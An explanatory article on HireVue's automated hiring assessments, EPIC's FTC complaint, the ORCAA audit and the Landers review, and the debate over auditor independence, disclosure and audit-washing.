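# HireVue as a test case for algorithmic auditing and AI accountability

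## What does HireVue's software do, and why did EPIC complain about it?

HireVue (now written Hirevue) is a Utah company that sells hiring software to large employers. Applicants record answers to interview questions on a phone or computer, or play short games. If the employer has bought automated scoring, the software rates the applicants and ranks them for a recruiter. The company added that scoring to its video-interview product in 2014. It has since faced a complaint to a federal regulator and commissioned an outside audit, and its products have gone through the bias audits that New York City requires employers to publish.

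An algorithmic audit evaluates an automated system against stated expectations, standards or claims. HireVue has become a common example in debates over who should carry out these audits, what access auditors should have, and how much of the results the public should see.

### How an assessment runs

In 2019 the software scored faces and voices as well as words. Harwell (2019) described a standard assessment in the Washington Post article *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*. It had half a dozen questions, took 30 minutes and yielded up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29 percent of the score, according to the company's chief psychologist, Nathan Mondragon. Word choice and tone of voice made up the rest. To decide which signals counted, HireVue gave the assessment to both strong and weak performers among the employer's current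 staff in the same job, and matched their answers with records such as sales quotas met. Applicants who looked and sounded like the successful staff scored well.

The recruiter then received a report card on each applicant that covered traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability" and placed the applicant in a high, medium or low tier. Employers could still interview people in the bottom tier. But Hilton's head of recruitment told Harwell that its recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the applicants the system ranked highly, so a low tier at Hilton was close to a rejection.

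The current system scores interviews only on the words candidates say. In January 2021, HireVue announced the end of facial analysis, and according to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), the system no longer scores tone of voice either. The speech-to-text service Rev.ai first transcribes the recording. A language model that HireVue has trained further on interview transcripts then converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. HireVue uses 19 versions of this model, one for each competency, such as adaptability or problem solving. A final model converts the vector into a score. HireVue trained this model to reproduce the ratings that expert human evaluators gave to similar answers, and penalized score gaps between demographic groups during training.

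HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* for customers reports an average correlation of 0.69 between the software's scores and human ratings across 99,411 answers. Squaring that figure shows that the scores account for a little under half of the variation in the ratings. The correlation measures agreement with raters. It doesn't establish the scores' validity, meaning whether they measure or predict what they are said to, such as how well someone will do the job. The guide also puts Rev.ai's average error rate in English below 10 percent of words, but that average doesn't show how the errors are distributed among speakers.

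The games work in a similar way, but an applicant's score is a prediction of how they would have done on a conventional psychometric test. HireVue collected data from people who both played a game and took the test, and the software learned which patterns of play went with which test results. Some games target cognitive abilities such as working memory, and another targets the "Big Five" personality traits.

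After scoring applicants, the software shows them in tiers and in ranked order, or "stack-ranked" in HireVue's product list (Hirevue, 2025). The employer sets the thresholds, tier labels and any pass mark, and decides who gets a further interview, a closer look from a recruiter or a rejection. Applicants may opt out of AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers on the same scale. HireVue says the decision always belongs to the employer, and it refers applicants who want to contest a decision to the employer.

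In June 2026 HireVue added AI Interviewer, which holds two-way spoken interviews, can score the answers against a rubric, and ranks applicants for a recruiter to review. It can also grade spoken English on fluency and pronunciation, so the company's rule of scoring interviews only on words does not cover all its products. At the launch, HireVue reported more than 1,150 customers and over 180 million assessments (Hirevue, 2026).

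### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Most bias testing in this field compares groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a threshold. The impact ratio, also called the adverse impact ratio, is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.70/0.75 = 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. In this example, the ratio would fall below 0.8 if fewer than 60% of women passed.

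With 20 men and 20 women, the 0.93 ratio above reflects a difference of one person, so HireVue also runs statistical tests such as Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a gap that large would arise by chance. A high ratio also doesn't show that a hiring method picks good candidates, since a coin toss would score close to a perfect 1.0 over enough applicants.

The ratio also depends on the passing threshold, which employers set. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, a gap that statisticians usually call small. If 75% of the higher group pass, about 68% of the lower group do, and the ratio is 0.91. If the employer raises the threshold until only 10% of the higher group pass, about 7% of the lower group do, and the ratio falls to 0.69, well under four-fifths, with the same software. HireVue argues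 in its statement that small differences in scores are likely to yield very similar passing rates, which holds for lenient thresholds.

### The complaint

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and EPIC accused the company of both.

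In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), EPIC accused HireVue of deceiving applicants about its use of facial recognition. HireVue had told applicants that it did not use "facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity recognition purposes." EPIC cited the FTC's definition of facial recognition technology, which covers both software that identifies people and software that analyses facial geometry to predict expression or emotion. HireVue's product did the latter, and the company advertised this.

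So the charge depended on the meaning of a term. HireVue meant that it did not try to identify anyone, and a reader can take the closing words about identity as limiting the whole sentence. *In re HireVue*, EPIC's web page on the case, quotes the denial without those words, which makes it look more absolute than it was. Still, a candidate who read that sentence and then took a test that scored their face had some reason to feel misled. EPIC could make this argument entirely from public statements.

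The unfairness charge required more proof. A practice is unfair under the statute if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities, and that they could not avoid this harm because 700 companies used the assessments and offered no way to opt out. It also argued that no benefits outweighed the harm, because HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for collecting the data and older ways of judging applicants were still available.

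Parts of EPIC's complaint overreached. By Harwell's count, the 700 companies used the video-interview software, but only a little over 100 employers used the automated scoring. Hilton's executives credited the system with cutting average hiring time from six weeks to five days, but that benefit went to an employer, and the statute concerns benefits to consumers and competition.

EPIC called HireVue's results "biased, unprovable and not replicable", according to The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019). The first two claims are in tension, because someone would have to test the results to show that they were biased, and EPIC's point was that nobody outside the company could. EPIC suspected bias for other reasons. A summary of the complaint on LexBlog mentions research in which emotion-reading software rated black faces as angrier than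 white ones, and the worry that scoring eye contact and rate of speech would penalize applicants with autism or Parkinson's disease. EPIC also argued that a model built on an employer's top performers can carry forward the bias in that employer's past hiring.

The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom Harwell interviewed, had led a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expression. Her team found that software had become good at detecting a scowl but remained poor at telling what it meant, since people also scowl when they concentrate. That is a serious objection to the validity of scoring faces, which accounted for up to 29 percent of a candidate's score, though it does not show which groups the scoring disadvantaged.

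EPIC's allegations about HireVue's own software concerned missing proof. It alleged that the company "has not ensured" accuracy, reliability or validity, and "has not established" that the assessments were free of unfair bias.

### Principles that did not bind the company

EPIC used two sets of principles to argue that HireVue owed the public such proof. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Among other things, they ask that people harmed by an AI system be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. EPIC's later *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* reports that 42 countries, including the United States, had endorsed them. The second set, the Universal Guidelines for AI, dates from a 2018 meeting in Brussels,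 and some 250 experts and 60 organisations have backed it. These guidelines go further, giving people the right to know the basis of any AI decision about them and requiring institutions to ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid.

Neither document was legally binding on HireVue. The OECD's principles are recommendations endorsed by governments, and the Universal Guidelines lack even that endorsement. EPIC therefore relied on a clause in the FTC's statute that lets the agency consider "established public policies" when it decides whether a practice is unfair. The OECD principles arguably qualified because governments had endorsed them. However, the same clause bars the agency from making public policy the primary basis for a finding of unfairness, so EPIC could use the principles to support a showing of injury but not as a substitute for one.

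EPIC asked the FTC to halt HireVue's scoring of applicants until the company made "substantial changes in business practices", Bloomberg Law reported. It also asked the FTC to make HireVue publish its algorithm and the criteria behind its assessments.

### HireVue's answer, and the FTC's

HireVue did not respond to The Washington Post's requests for comment on the complaint, but its chief technology officer, Loren Larsen, had answered much the same criticisms from Harwell two weeks earlier. Larsen called the critics uninformed and said that human recruiters were the "ultimate black box", since they turn people down over their shoes or how they tucked in a shirt. The company checked its results with "world-class bias testing", and a board of expert advisers reviewed its methods. Applicants did not get their scores, which Larsen called "not relevant".

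The comparison with human recruiters is fair, and anyone who objects to the software should have to say what it would replace. But the comparison needs to be tested with data, which HireVue had. The company declined to open the system to an independent audit, though Larsen said it was "exploring the use of an independent auditor".

The FTC confirmed that it had received the complaint and declined to say more. EPIC had some reason to hope for action, since EPIC (2019) credited its earlier complaint about Facebook's use of facial recognition with contributing to that year's FTC settlement with the company. But no record of any public FTC action on the HireVue complaint has turned up. EPIC's case page lists none, and EPIC (2021) mentioned none when it welcomed the end of HireVue's facial analysis, though it would have had good reason to. In Davisson (2024), *Statement of John Davisson*, EPIC's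 director of litigation praised the agency's recent privacy enforcement before Congress and named ten companies as examples of its targets, including the pharmacy chain Rite Aid but not HireVue. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so staff may have looked into the matter without disclosing it.

### What outsiders could not test

EPIC could support its deception charge with HireVue's published statements alone, but the bias charge required knowing who passed and which group each applicant belonged to. HireVue held the scores, and applicants never saw even their own. According to its guide, HireVue relies on employers for the demographic data it uses to monitor live assessments for adverse impact. An outsider would therefore have needed cooperation from both HireVue and the employers. The remedy EPIC asked for would have solved only part of this problem. Researchers with access to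 the algorithm could have run test answers through it, but selection rates depend on real applicants and on the thresholds each employer sets.

MIT Technology Review made a similar point about the whole industry that November, writing that most companies would not release their data or explain their algorithms, which made bias very hard to prove and helped explain why there had been no major lawsuits. An Illinois law due to take effect in January 2020 required employers to tell applicants about AI in video interviews and get their consent, but it gave no one the means to check the software's judgments.

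Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether an employer used HireVue's AI at all. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf and Indigenous employee whom Intuit had turned down for promotion after a HireVue interview. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was based on a mistake about the technology, because Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment.

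## What did the ORCAA audit examine, and what did HireVue say it showed?

Seven weeks after EPIC filed its complaint, HireVue told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an independent auditor. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* had made her a well-known critic of automated decisions. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) is an eight-page report, dated 15 December, on work from April and May of that year.

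### One use case and four steps

The audit covered a single use case, pre-built assessments for early-career applicants, including students on college campuses. These assessments turn recorded answers and games into scores for eight competencies, such as communication, dependability and cognitive ability. The employer then ranks the applicants. The highest-ranked go on to an in-person interview, a person reviews the middle group, and the lowest-ranked are rejected. A low score could therefore end an application before anyone at the employer had looked at it.

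ORCAA then interviewed people with a stake in the system and asked them how it could fail and what that would mean for them. It spoke to data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff at HireVue. It also spoke to a HireVue customer, an AI fairness researcher and three organizations that represented applicants: Integrate Advisors for neuro-atypical candidates, and Jopwell and re:work for minority candidates. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, drawing on HireVue's account, lists job candidates among the interviewees, but ORCAA's list includes only the groups that represent them.

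The third step was what ORCAA calls an ethical matrix, a grid of stakeholders and their concerns. A cell might pair neuro-atypical applicants with the worry that they would misread a question. ORCAA and HireVue reviewed the grid together to find any concern that would threaten the whole system or be a "dealbreaker" for a stakeholder. The report leaves out the completed grid, so readers can't tell which concerns the two firms set aside.

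Finally, ORCAA and HireVue drew up a task list for each of four priority concerns: biased scores, accessibility, candidates who opt out, and candidates who don't understand what the assessment is looking for. Of the 20 steps on these lists, six predated the audit, HireVue had finished four since, and ten were in progress or planned. ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of this progress and did not verify it.

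ORCAA describes the process as "an extended conversation", and this approach can reveal problems that a table of scores would not show. For example, stakeholders asked who was opting out. HireVue checked its records and found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment partway through, though it had no data on people who left before starting. If selection rates count only the people who finish, a group can appear to be treated fairly even when many of its members drop out.

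### The release test

ORCAA's main finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also found that the scoring models accurately predicted the ratings that trained reviewers would have given, or the results of conventional psychometric tests. But the report has no figures to support either finding. It gives no selection rate or impact ratio for any real group of applicants, only an invented example to explain the arithmetic.

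The report describes the two-part test HireVue applies before releasing an assessment. The first part is practical significance, meaning the size of the gap between groups. An impact ratio above 0.8 counts as no evidence of adverse impact, provided there are at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. A ratio below 0.8 is inconclusive if the sample is small, or if the ratio is just below 0.8 and two other measures of the gap are reassuring. Any other result counts as evidence of adverse impact. The second part is statistical significance, for which HireVue runs a z-test and treats a gap as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

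HireVue withholds an assessment only if it fails both parts. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, HireVue advises the employer not to disqualify anyone based on the assessment, and it monitors the results, adjusts the model or gathers more data.

Suppose 105 of 350 white applicants pass and 10 of 50 black applicants do. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.67, well under four-fifths. But chance would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time, so the assessment fails only the first part and HireVue could release it with the advice attached. The leniency is reasonable because four more passes among the 50 black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.93. But the protection then depends on employers following the advice, and the report has no information on how many do.

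HireVue also removes inputs that correlate strongly with race, gender or age, unless they are very predictive of the outcome, in which case they can stay in the model if the scores pass the release test. On accents, HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. The report does not give the result of the comparison.

### Short answers and human review

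Before scoring an interview, the software checks that the recording contains enough speech. If the voice is inaudible or the clip is very short, it sends the video to a human reviewer. HireVue, which calls this "thresholding", had introduced it because scoring near-empty answers by algorithm might disadvantage some groups.

About 5% of videos went to human review this way. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnicity, and HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers to score them accurately, then started scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in review rates.

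It's much less clear that the change helped the applicants, because the report doesn't include their scores after it. A model that imitates human ratings would presumably give "I don't know" a low score, and in the audited use case the lowest-ranked applicants were rejected. Some applicants whose answers a person would once have reviewed may therefore have had no human reviewer. But reviewers may have scored the same answers just as low, in which case the applicants lost little. ORCAA was similarly unsure whether human review would help or hurt candidates with head coverings, whose videos might also go to review more often. To find out whether the change helped short-answer applicants, HireVue would have had to compare how they fared before and after it, group by group. HireVue was also considering a follow-up question, such as "Could you say more?", which would at least give applicants another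 chance.

### The announcement and the dispute

When HireVue (2021) announced the results on 12 January, it wrote that, according to the audit, "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias. ORCAA's sentence begins "The assessments", and its report was about pre-built assessments for early-career hiring. Replacing "The" with the company's name makes the finding read as if it covered everything HireVue sold. In *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day, HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), quoted more of the sentence but added "HireVue" inside the quotation marks without brackets.

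Both texts said that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates. But they called it "representative", while ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". They also left out ORCAA's statement that this was not a comprehensive audit. The audit excluded custom assessments, which HireVue builds around outcomes an employer chooses, such as sales or performance reviews. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) later reported that, according to HireVue, the audit showed the company's software did not harbor bias.

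The most detailed criticism came from Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, a Fast Company article reposted on a blog, Engler (2021) accused HireVue of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that ORCAA had cleared all its assessments. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, disputed this in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue told The Markup that it had made the report public and that the press release had specified the scope. Zuloaga defended the word "representative", saying the use case overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates take. That may well be true, since ORCAA wrote only "not necessarily", but it doesn't explain why HireVue dropped the auditor's caveat.

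The report was public only in a limited sense. To download it, Engler had to agree not to share it in any way, and he gave this as his reason for not quoting it. HireVue could therefore publish the report's most favorable sentence, while Engler, who had read the caveats, felt unable to print them. In TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, HireVue denied that the terms amounted to a true nondisclosure agreement. Zuloaga said the report might contain proprietary methods and that the company didn't want people to quote it "haphazardly", though HireVue itself had just altered a quotation from it.

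Engler and others also objected that ORCAA had not tested the system itself. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA examined only HireVue's documentation and did not independently analyze its data or directly evaluate its models. HireVue replied that it had not limited ORCAA's access. In HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Zuloaga added that ORCAA had asked for several specific analyses of the data and models, and that HireVue's science team had supplied everything ORCAA requested.

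These accounts are compatible. ORCAA could have had all the access it wanted and still left the calculations to HireVue. The report's wording suggests this, since it has HireVue "discovering" the cause of the review gap and studying its own historical data for dropouts. Zuloaga's account does suggest that ORCAA did more than read documents, which is how Brookings had described the audit. Parker argued that lines of code matter less than how a company has thought through the effects on people. He has a point about code, since bias of this kind shows up in who passes, but that is also a reason for an auditor to calculate the pass rates itself.

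### Who wanted a narrow audit?

Engler and HireVue gave conflicting accounts of why the audit was so narrow. According to Engler, the report made clear that ORCAA had proposed "more holistic examinations", implying that HireVue had refused them. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit, including one of its process in general, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case to make the discussions concrete.

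The report does not support Engler, since it contains no proposal for a wider examination. According to the report, ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use case because complex examples are more instructive, and defining the use case was part of the first step. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jake Appel, later defended the approach to TechTarget, saying that his firm had wanted a use case it could explore exhaustively and that, if the result seemed too narrow, the answer might be more audits of specific contexts. So the evidence favors HireVue on this point, although O'Neil, who could have settled it, would not discuss the audit with either Engler or The Markup.

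Engler's claim that the audit missed the products that drew the most criticism is better supported. The audit did not cover custom assessments, some of which predict job performance. Facial analysis appears in the report only as a feature that worried stakeholders and that HireVue was already removing.

### Why facial analysis ended

HireVue announced the end of facial analysis in the same press release as the audit, but it called the decision independent of the audit, and the dates support that. HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in March 2020, a month before ORCAA started work, according to SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*. EPIC placed the move a year after its complaint, but that is when HireVue announced it. The change itself came four months after the complaint. Older assessments kept the feature until their next annual review, so some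 employers were probably still using it when HireVue announced its end.

HireVue gave two reasons for dropping facial analysis. The press release said internal research had found that software had become so much better at analyzing language that facial data no longer added significant value. According to Zuloaga in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The other reason was public concern. Parker told Wired that the feature "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern".

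The 0.25% figure and the 2019 figure, that facial movements could account for 29% of a score, can both be right. A signal can make up a large part of a score and still add little to the accuracy of the prediction if it mostly repeats what the applicant's words already show. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely". But this also means that applicants had put up with the most disputed part of the assessment for very little gain in accuracy, and critics had been asking for evidence of such a gain.

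Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, was one of the first four members of HireVue's expert advisory board, set up in 2019. He reportedly quit that same year over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. In its January press release, HireVue cited the board as evidence of its commitment to fairness but did not mention the resignation. HireVue later also dropped tone of voice and pauses from new models, again because it said they added little predictive value.

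### The Landers review

HireVue also commissioned Richard Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist, to review whether its assessments met the professional standards of his field. He finished in October 2020, and the summary that HireVue (2021) published the following April is more informative about validity than ORCAA's report. Landers based his review on 18 hours of meetings and reading. He spent nine of those hours reading 983 pages, or about 33 seconds a page, not counting the time he spent on the draft. HireVue saw the draft and suggested factual corrections.

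Landers concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards. The company had reported an average correlation of 0.47 between its predictions and outcomes such as job performance or staff turnover, across 20 studies and 83,569 people. Unlike agreement with human raters, this correlation is evidence about actual jobs, but Landers noted that HireVue had not described the outcome measures in enough depth.

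He also found that human evaluators, whose ratings the software is trained to imitate, agreed with one another less than he thought desirable. HireVue had never validated its impulse-control game against an existing measure, and the "emotional stability" scale in its personality game seemed to measure something closer to extraversion. Many of HireVue's validity figures also appeared to come from the same samples it had used to develop the scoring.

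Landers found no significant adverse impact in HireVue's figures for interviews, but those figures assumed a pass mark at the 34th percentile, which about two-thirds of applicants would clear. An employer that set a higher pass mark could see much lower impact ratios with the same scores. He recommended studying each customer's applicants separately.

HireVue (2021) announced the review in a press release on 7 April and accurately quoted its favorable conclusion. It also quoted Landers as finding that HireVue's analysis of jobs led to trustworthy "validation evidence and subsequent hiring decisions". In the published summary, Landers calls the evidence trustworthy but does not say the same about the hiring decisions. The press release mentioned none of the weaknesses he listed. The only area for improvement it named, the need to combine interviews with chatbots, does not appear in his summary.

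## Was it an independent audit, and what would have made it one?

In October 2022 HireVue wrote to the New York City agency drafting rules for Local Law 144, the city's law on bias audits of hiring software. HireVue (2022) said it had voluntarily submitted its design methods to "independent 3rd party audits", meaning ORCAA's audit and the Landers review. Two months earlier, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had cited the ORCAA audit while discussing the conflicts of interest in first- and second-party audits.

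### Where a hired consultant fits

In a first-party audit, a company audits its own product. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty, such as a customer, does the audit or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does the audit, usually against standards set in advance. Raji and colleagues use these definitions, and one of their examples of a third-party audit is a nonprofit's human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, although Facebook had hired the nonprofit.

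By that example, HireVue's label was fair, because ORCAA was a separate firm that HireVue had hired specifically to do an audit. But *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies an audit by a contractor as second-party and reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to the company. The paper discusses HireVue by name and lists O'Neil as a second-party auditor. Raji is an author of both papers, so even close collaborators use the terms differently.

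Raji and colleagues also distinguish internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the audited company, from external oversight, by people with no such tie. ORCAA had a contract with HireVue, so its audit was internal oversight, even if it was also third-party. They warn that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one if the company picks and pays the auditor, determines the scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards. HireVue picked and paid ORCAA, chose the use case, and vouched for its own progress on the fixes, but it says it set no limits on access.

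In January 2023 HireVue wrote that it had "commissioned a number of independent audits". A commissioned audit can be independent, but only if something protects the auditor from pressure by the client.

### How other industries protect auditors

Raji and colleagues looked for such protections in 13 audit schemes outside AI, including those for organic food labels and nursing homes. They compared the schemes on five design features: how the target and scope are set, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges (mainly access), professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit.

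Audited companies often select and pay their auditors, as they do in six of the ten third-party schemes, including audits of company accounts and safety tests of children's products. But in all six, the auditor needs accreditation or similar recognition from an official body, and the researchers class only first-party and second-party schemes as elective. So HireVue's payment doesn't by itself disqualify ORCAA. The problem is that HireVue could have dropped the audit, and no official body would have backed ORCAA if it had insisted on something HireVue disliked.

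There is good evidence that who pays the auditor matters. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. But studies of mandatory auditor rotation give mixed results, because an auditor who stays longer also learns more about the firm. None of these studies concerned algorithms, and Raji and colleagues call their own selection incomplete. Still, a car inspector has an emissions limit to apply, while someone auditing an algorithm for fairness in 2020 had far more discretion, and so more room to be lenient.

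ORCAA's focus on a single use case fits the advice of Raji and colleagues, who want auditors to ask precise questions, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, instead of "Is there bias?" But they object to the client's control over what is audited. They suggest a national system for reporting incidents, which would direct auditors to the products that draw complaints. In nursing homes, complaints predicted how a home would do at later inspections. If auditors had used complaints to choose their target in 2020, they would probably have examined facial analysis first. However, people in low-income and minority neighborhoods are less likely to complain about things like street conditions, and a rejected applicant who never sees a score has little to report.

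Raji and colleagues consider access the weakest feature of AI auditing. All the schemes they surveyed give auditors some way to see confidential information, but it also matters who handles that information first. One study of the accounting firm PwC's monitoring work found that the firm missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. HireVue's science team also handled the information first, since it ran the analyses that ORCAA asked for. There is no sign that the team screened anything, but readers can't rule it out from ORCAA's report. Trade secrets are a poor excuse for this arrangement, because the US standards agency NIST tests companies' face recognition models through a custom interface that protects the models.

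Professional standards make auditors more consistent. Food safety inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial found that training and peer review improved their accuracy and consistency. But if standards are too detailed, auditors start ticking boxes. ORCAA had the opposite problem, because apart from legal tests such as the four-fifths rule, it had no standards to hold HireVue to. It wrote that there are "few hard and fast rules" on fairness and bias.

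Raji and colleagues propose a registry that would hold every audit report and release at least a summary, either to the public or to people who apply for access. This would end both nondisclosure agreements and the client's review before publication. ORCAA relied on HireVue to distribute its audit report. On the day of the announcement, Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, told readers of ORCAA's website to download the report from HireVue. Publicity also has drawbacks. A study of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found that grades were inflated and that inspectors' time had shifted away from more serious hazards.

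### The Pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, a hiring company that scores applicants on games, had already tried a different arrangement. It hired computer scientists from Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to audit its software over three months in 2020. Engler compared the two audits in his Brookings paper and much preferred this one. The Northeastern team examined seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients, and worked directly with the documentation, data and source code. It did not tell Pymetrics in advance what the examination would involve. Pymetrics paid for the audit with a grant, delivered before the results, and the researchers kept the right to report publicly, though the code and data stayed confidential.

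Engler also proposed standards for such audits. Applied to the two cases, four of them come out as follows.

| Engler's test | ORCAA and HireVue | Northeastern and Pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | HireVue paid and controlled access to the report; payment terms unpublished | Pymetrics paid before the results; auditors could publish, but Pymetrics staff were co-authors |
| Representative sample | One use case, "not necessarily common or representative" | Seven models, some picked at random |
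| Direct access to data, code or models | No sign of it; HireVue's staff supplied the analyses | Yes, to data and source code |
| Adversarial checks | None reported; ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on fixes | Artificial data and test attacks on the system |

The Northeastern audit does better on every row, but it has weaknesses. The published results confirmed that the modeling process met the legal bar for non-discrimination but gave no bias statistics for the finished models, so the public learned about as little on that point as it did from ORCAA. The audit also left out validity. Wilson told HR Brew that he didn't feel qualified to judge whether the games picked good workers, since "I'm not a cognitive scientist." HireVue had at least commissioned Landers to examine that question.

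Critics doubted its independence as well. Raji and colleagues object that the auditors called their method a "cooperative audit" and let Pymetrics help frame the questions. This is compatible with Engler's account, since a company can agree to the questions without knowing which tests will follow, but it gives the company a say in which questions are left out. When the team presented the work at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, many members of that community signed an open letter. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, the letter criticized Pymetrics for marketing a "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its own employees had co-written.

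Engler noticed that the more thorough audit came from academics with other income, and the thinner one from a firm that depends on its fees. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though the trial with environmental auditors points the same way. The comparison does show that HireVue could have had a better audit in 2020 without waiting for a regulator. A contract could have provided for payment in advance, a random sample of assessments, direct access to the data and a guaranteed right to publish. Engler thought that under clear standards the HireVue exercise might not count as an audit, only as "a case study or review".

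### Why auditors accept such terms

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people in algorithmic auditing about their work. They identified 438 people at 189 organizations with some connection to the field, sent a survey to all the organizations and received 152 responses. Of those respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit. They also interviewed ten leading figures, including O'Neil.

O'Neil said that she couldn't demand disclosure because ORCAA's clients "simply won't hire me." The survey suggests this is normal. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements. An auditor who insists on publishing loses the job to one who doesn't. A law requiring disclosure would remove that pressure because it would bind every client.

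Access was a common problem for hired auditors too. About 58% of second-party auditors said they lacked access they needed to data or technical details, compared with none of the first-party auditors. Only 16 second-party auditors answered the survey, so that is at most nine people. More auditors answered the questions about follow-up. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made, and 65% said they could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time. HireVue did agree to a list of fixes with ORCAA, which is more than many auditors get, although the published list has no deadlines.

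ORCAA also compares well with its peers on consulting the people an algorithm affects. Only 41% of the auditors surveyed said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, and only two could point to documents showing they had done so. ORCAA named the groups it consulted in its report. Nine respondents named O'Neil among the best in the field, more than named anyone else. Costanza-Chock and colleagues note that the auditors on this "best in class" list had all written public, peer-reviewed audits. The HireVue report, the only published audit they cite for her, does not fully fit that description.

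The paper ends with six recommendations:

- require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards
- notify people when an algorithm helps to decide about them
- make companies disclose the key findings for peer review
- consider real-world harm, with a standard way to report it
- involve the people most likely to suffer harm
- evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them

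Nearly all respondents (95%) supported compulsory audits, though they disagreed over whether to cover every AI system or only high-stakes ones. The auditors among them would gain business from such a law, and most of the others were researchers or advocates already interested in auditing, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of opinion outside the field. Most respondents (82%) also wanted compulsory disclosure, but disagreed over whether to release everything or only key metrics.

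Accreditation was far less popular, and 75 respondents ranked it last among the regulatory options. The worry is that it could become a rubber stamp, or shut out journalists and community groups who have exposed harmful systems without credentials. Raji and colleagues looked at other industries and found strong support for it. The two positions are compatible if accreditation applies only to auditors paid by the company they audit, since a journalist who takes no money from HireVue can be independent of it without a license.

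### Was it audit-washing?

Audit-washing, a term Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used in a 2022 paper, means using a weak, narrow or misdescribed audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the audit shows. Even an honest audit can be used this way. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method while facing lawsuits over how it had collected images of people's faces.

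The charge fits HireVue's January 2021 announcement, which left out ORCAA's main caveats. HireVue was more careful in its letter to New York, where "design methods" fairly describes what ORCAA and Landers reviewed. But it told the city that it had made the results public, and the letter's footnotes linked to HireVue's own announcements of the two audits, including the blog post with the altered quotation. HireVue also used its experience with the audits to argue for a lighter rule that would let customers rely on the vendor's audit instead of getting a third-party audit of the software as they had deployed it.

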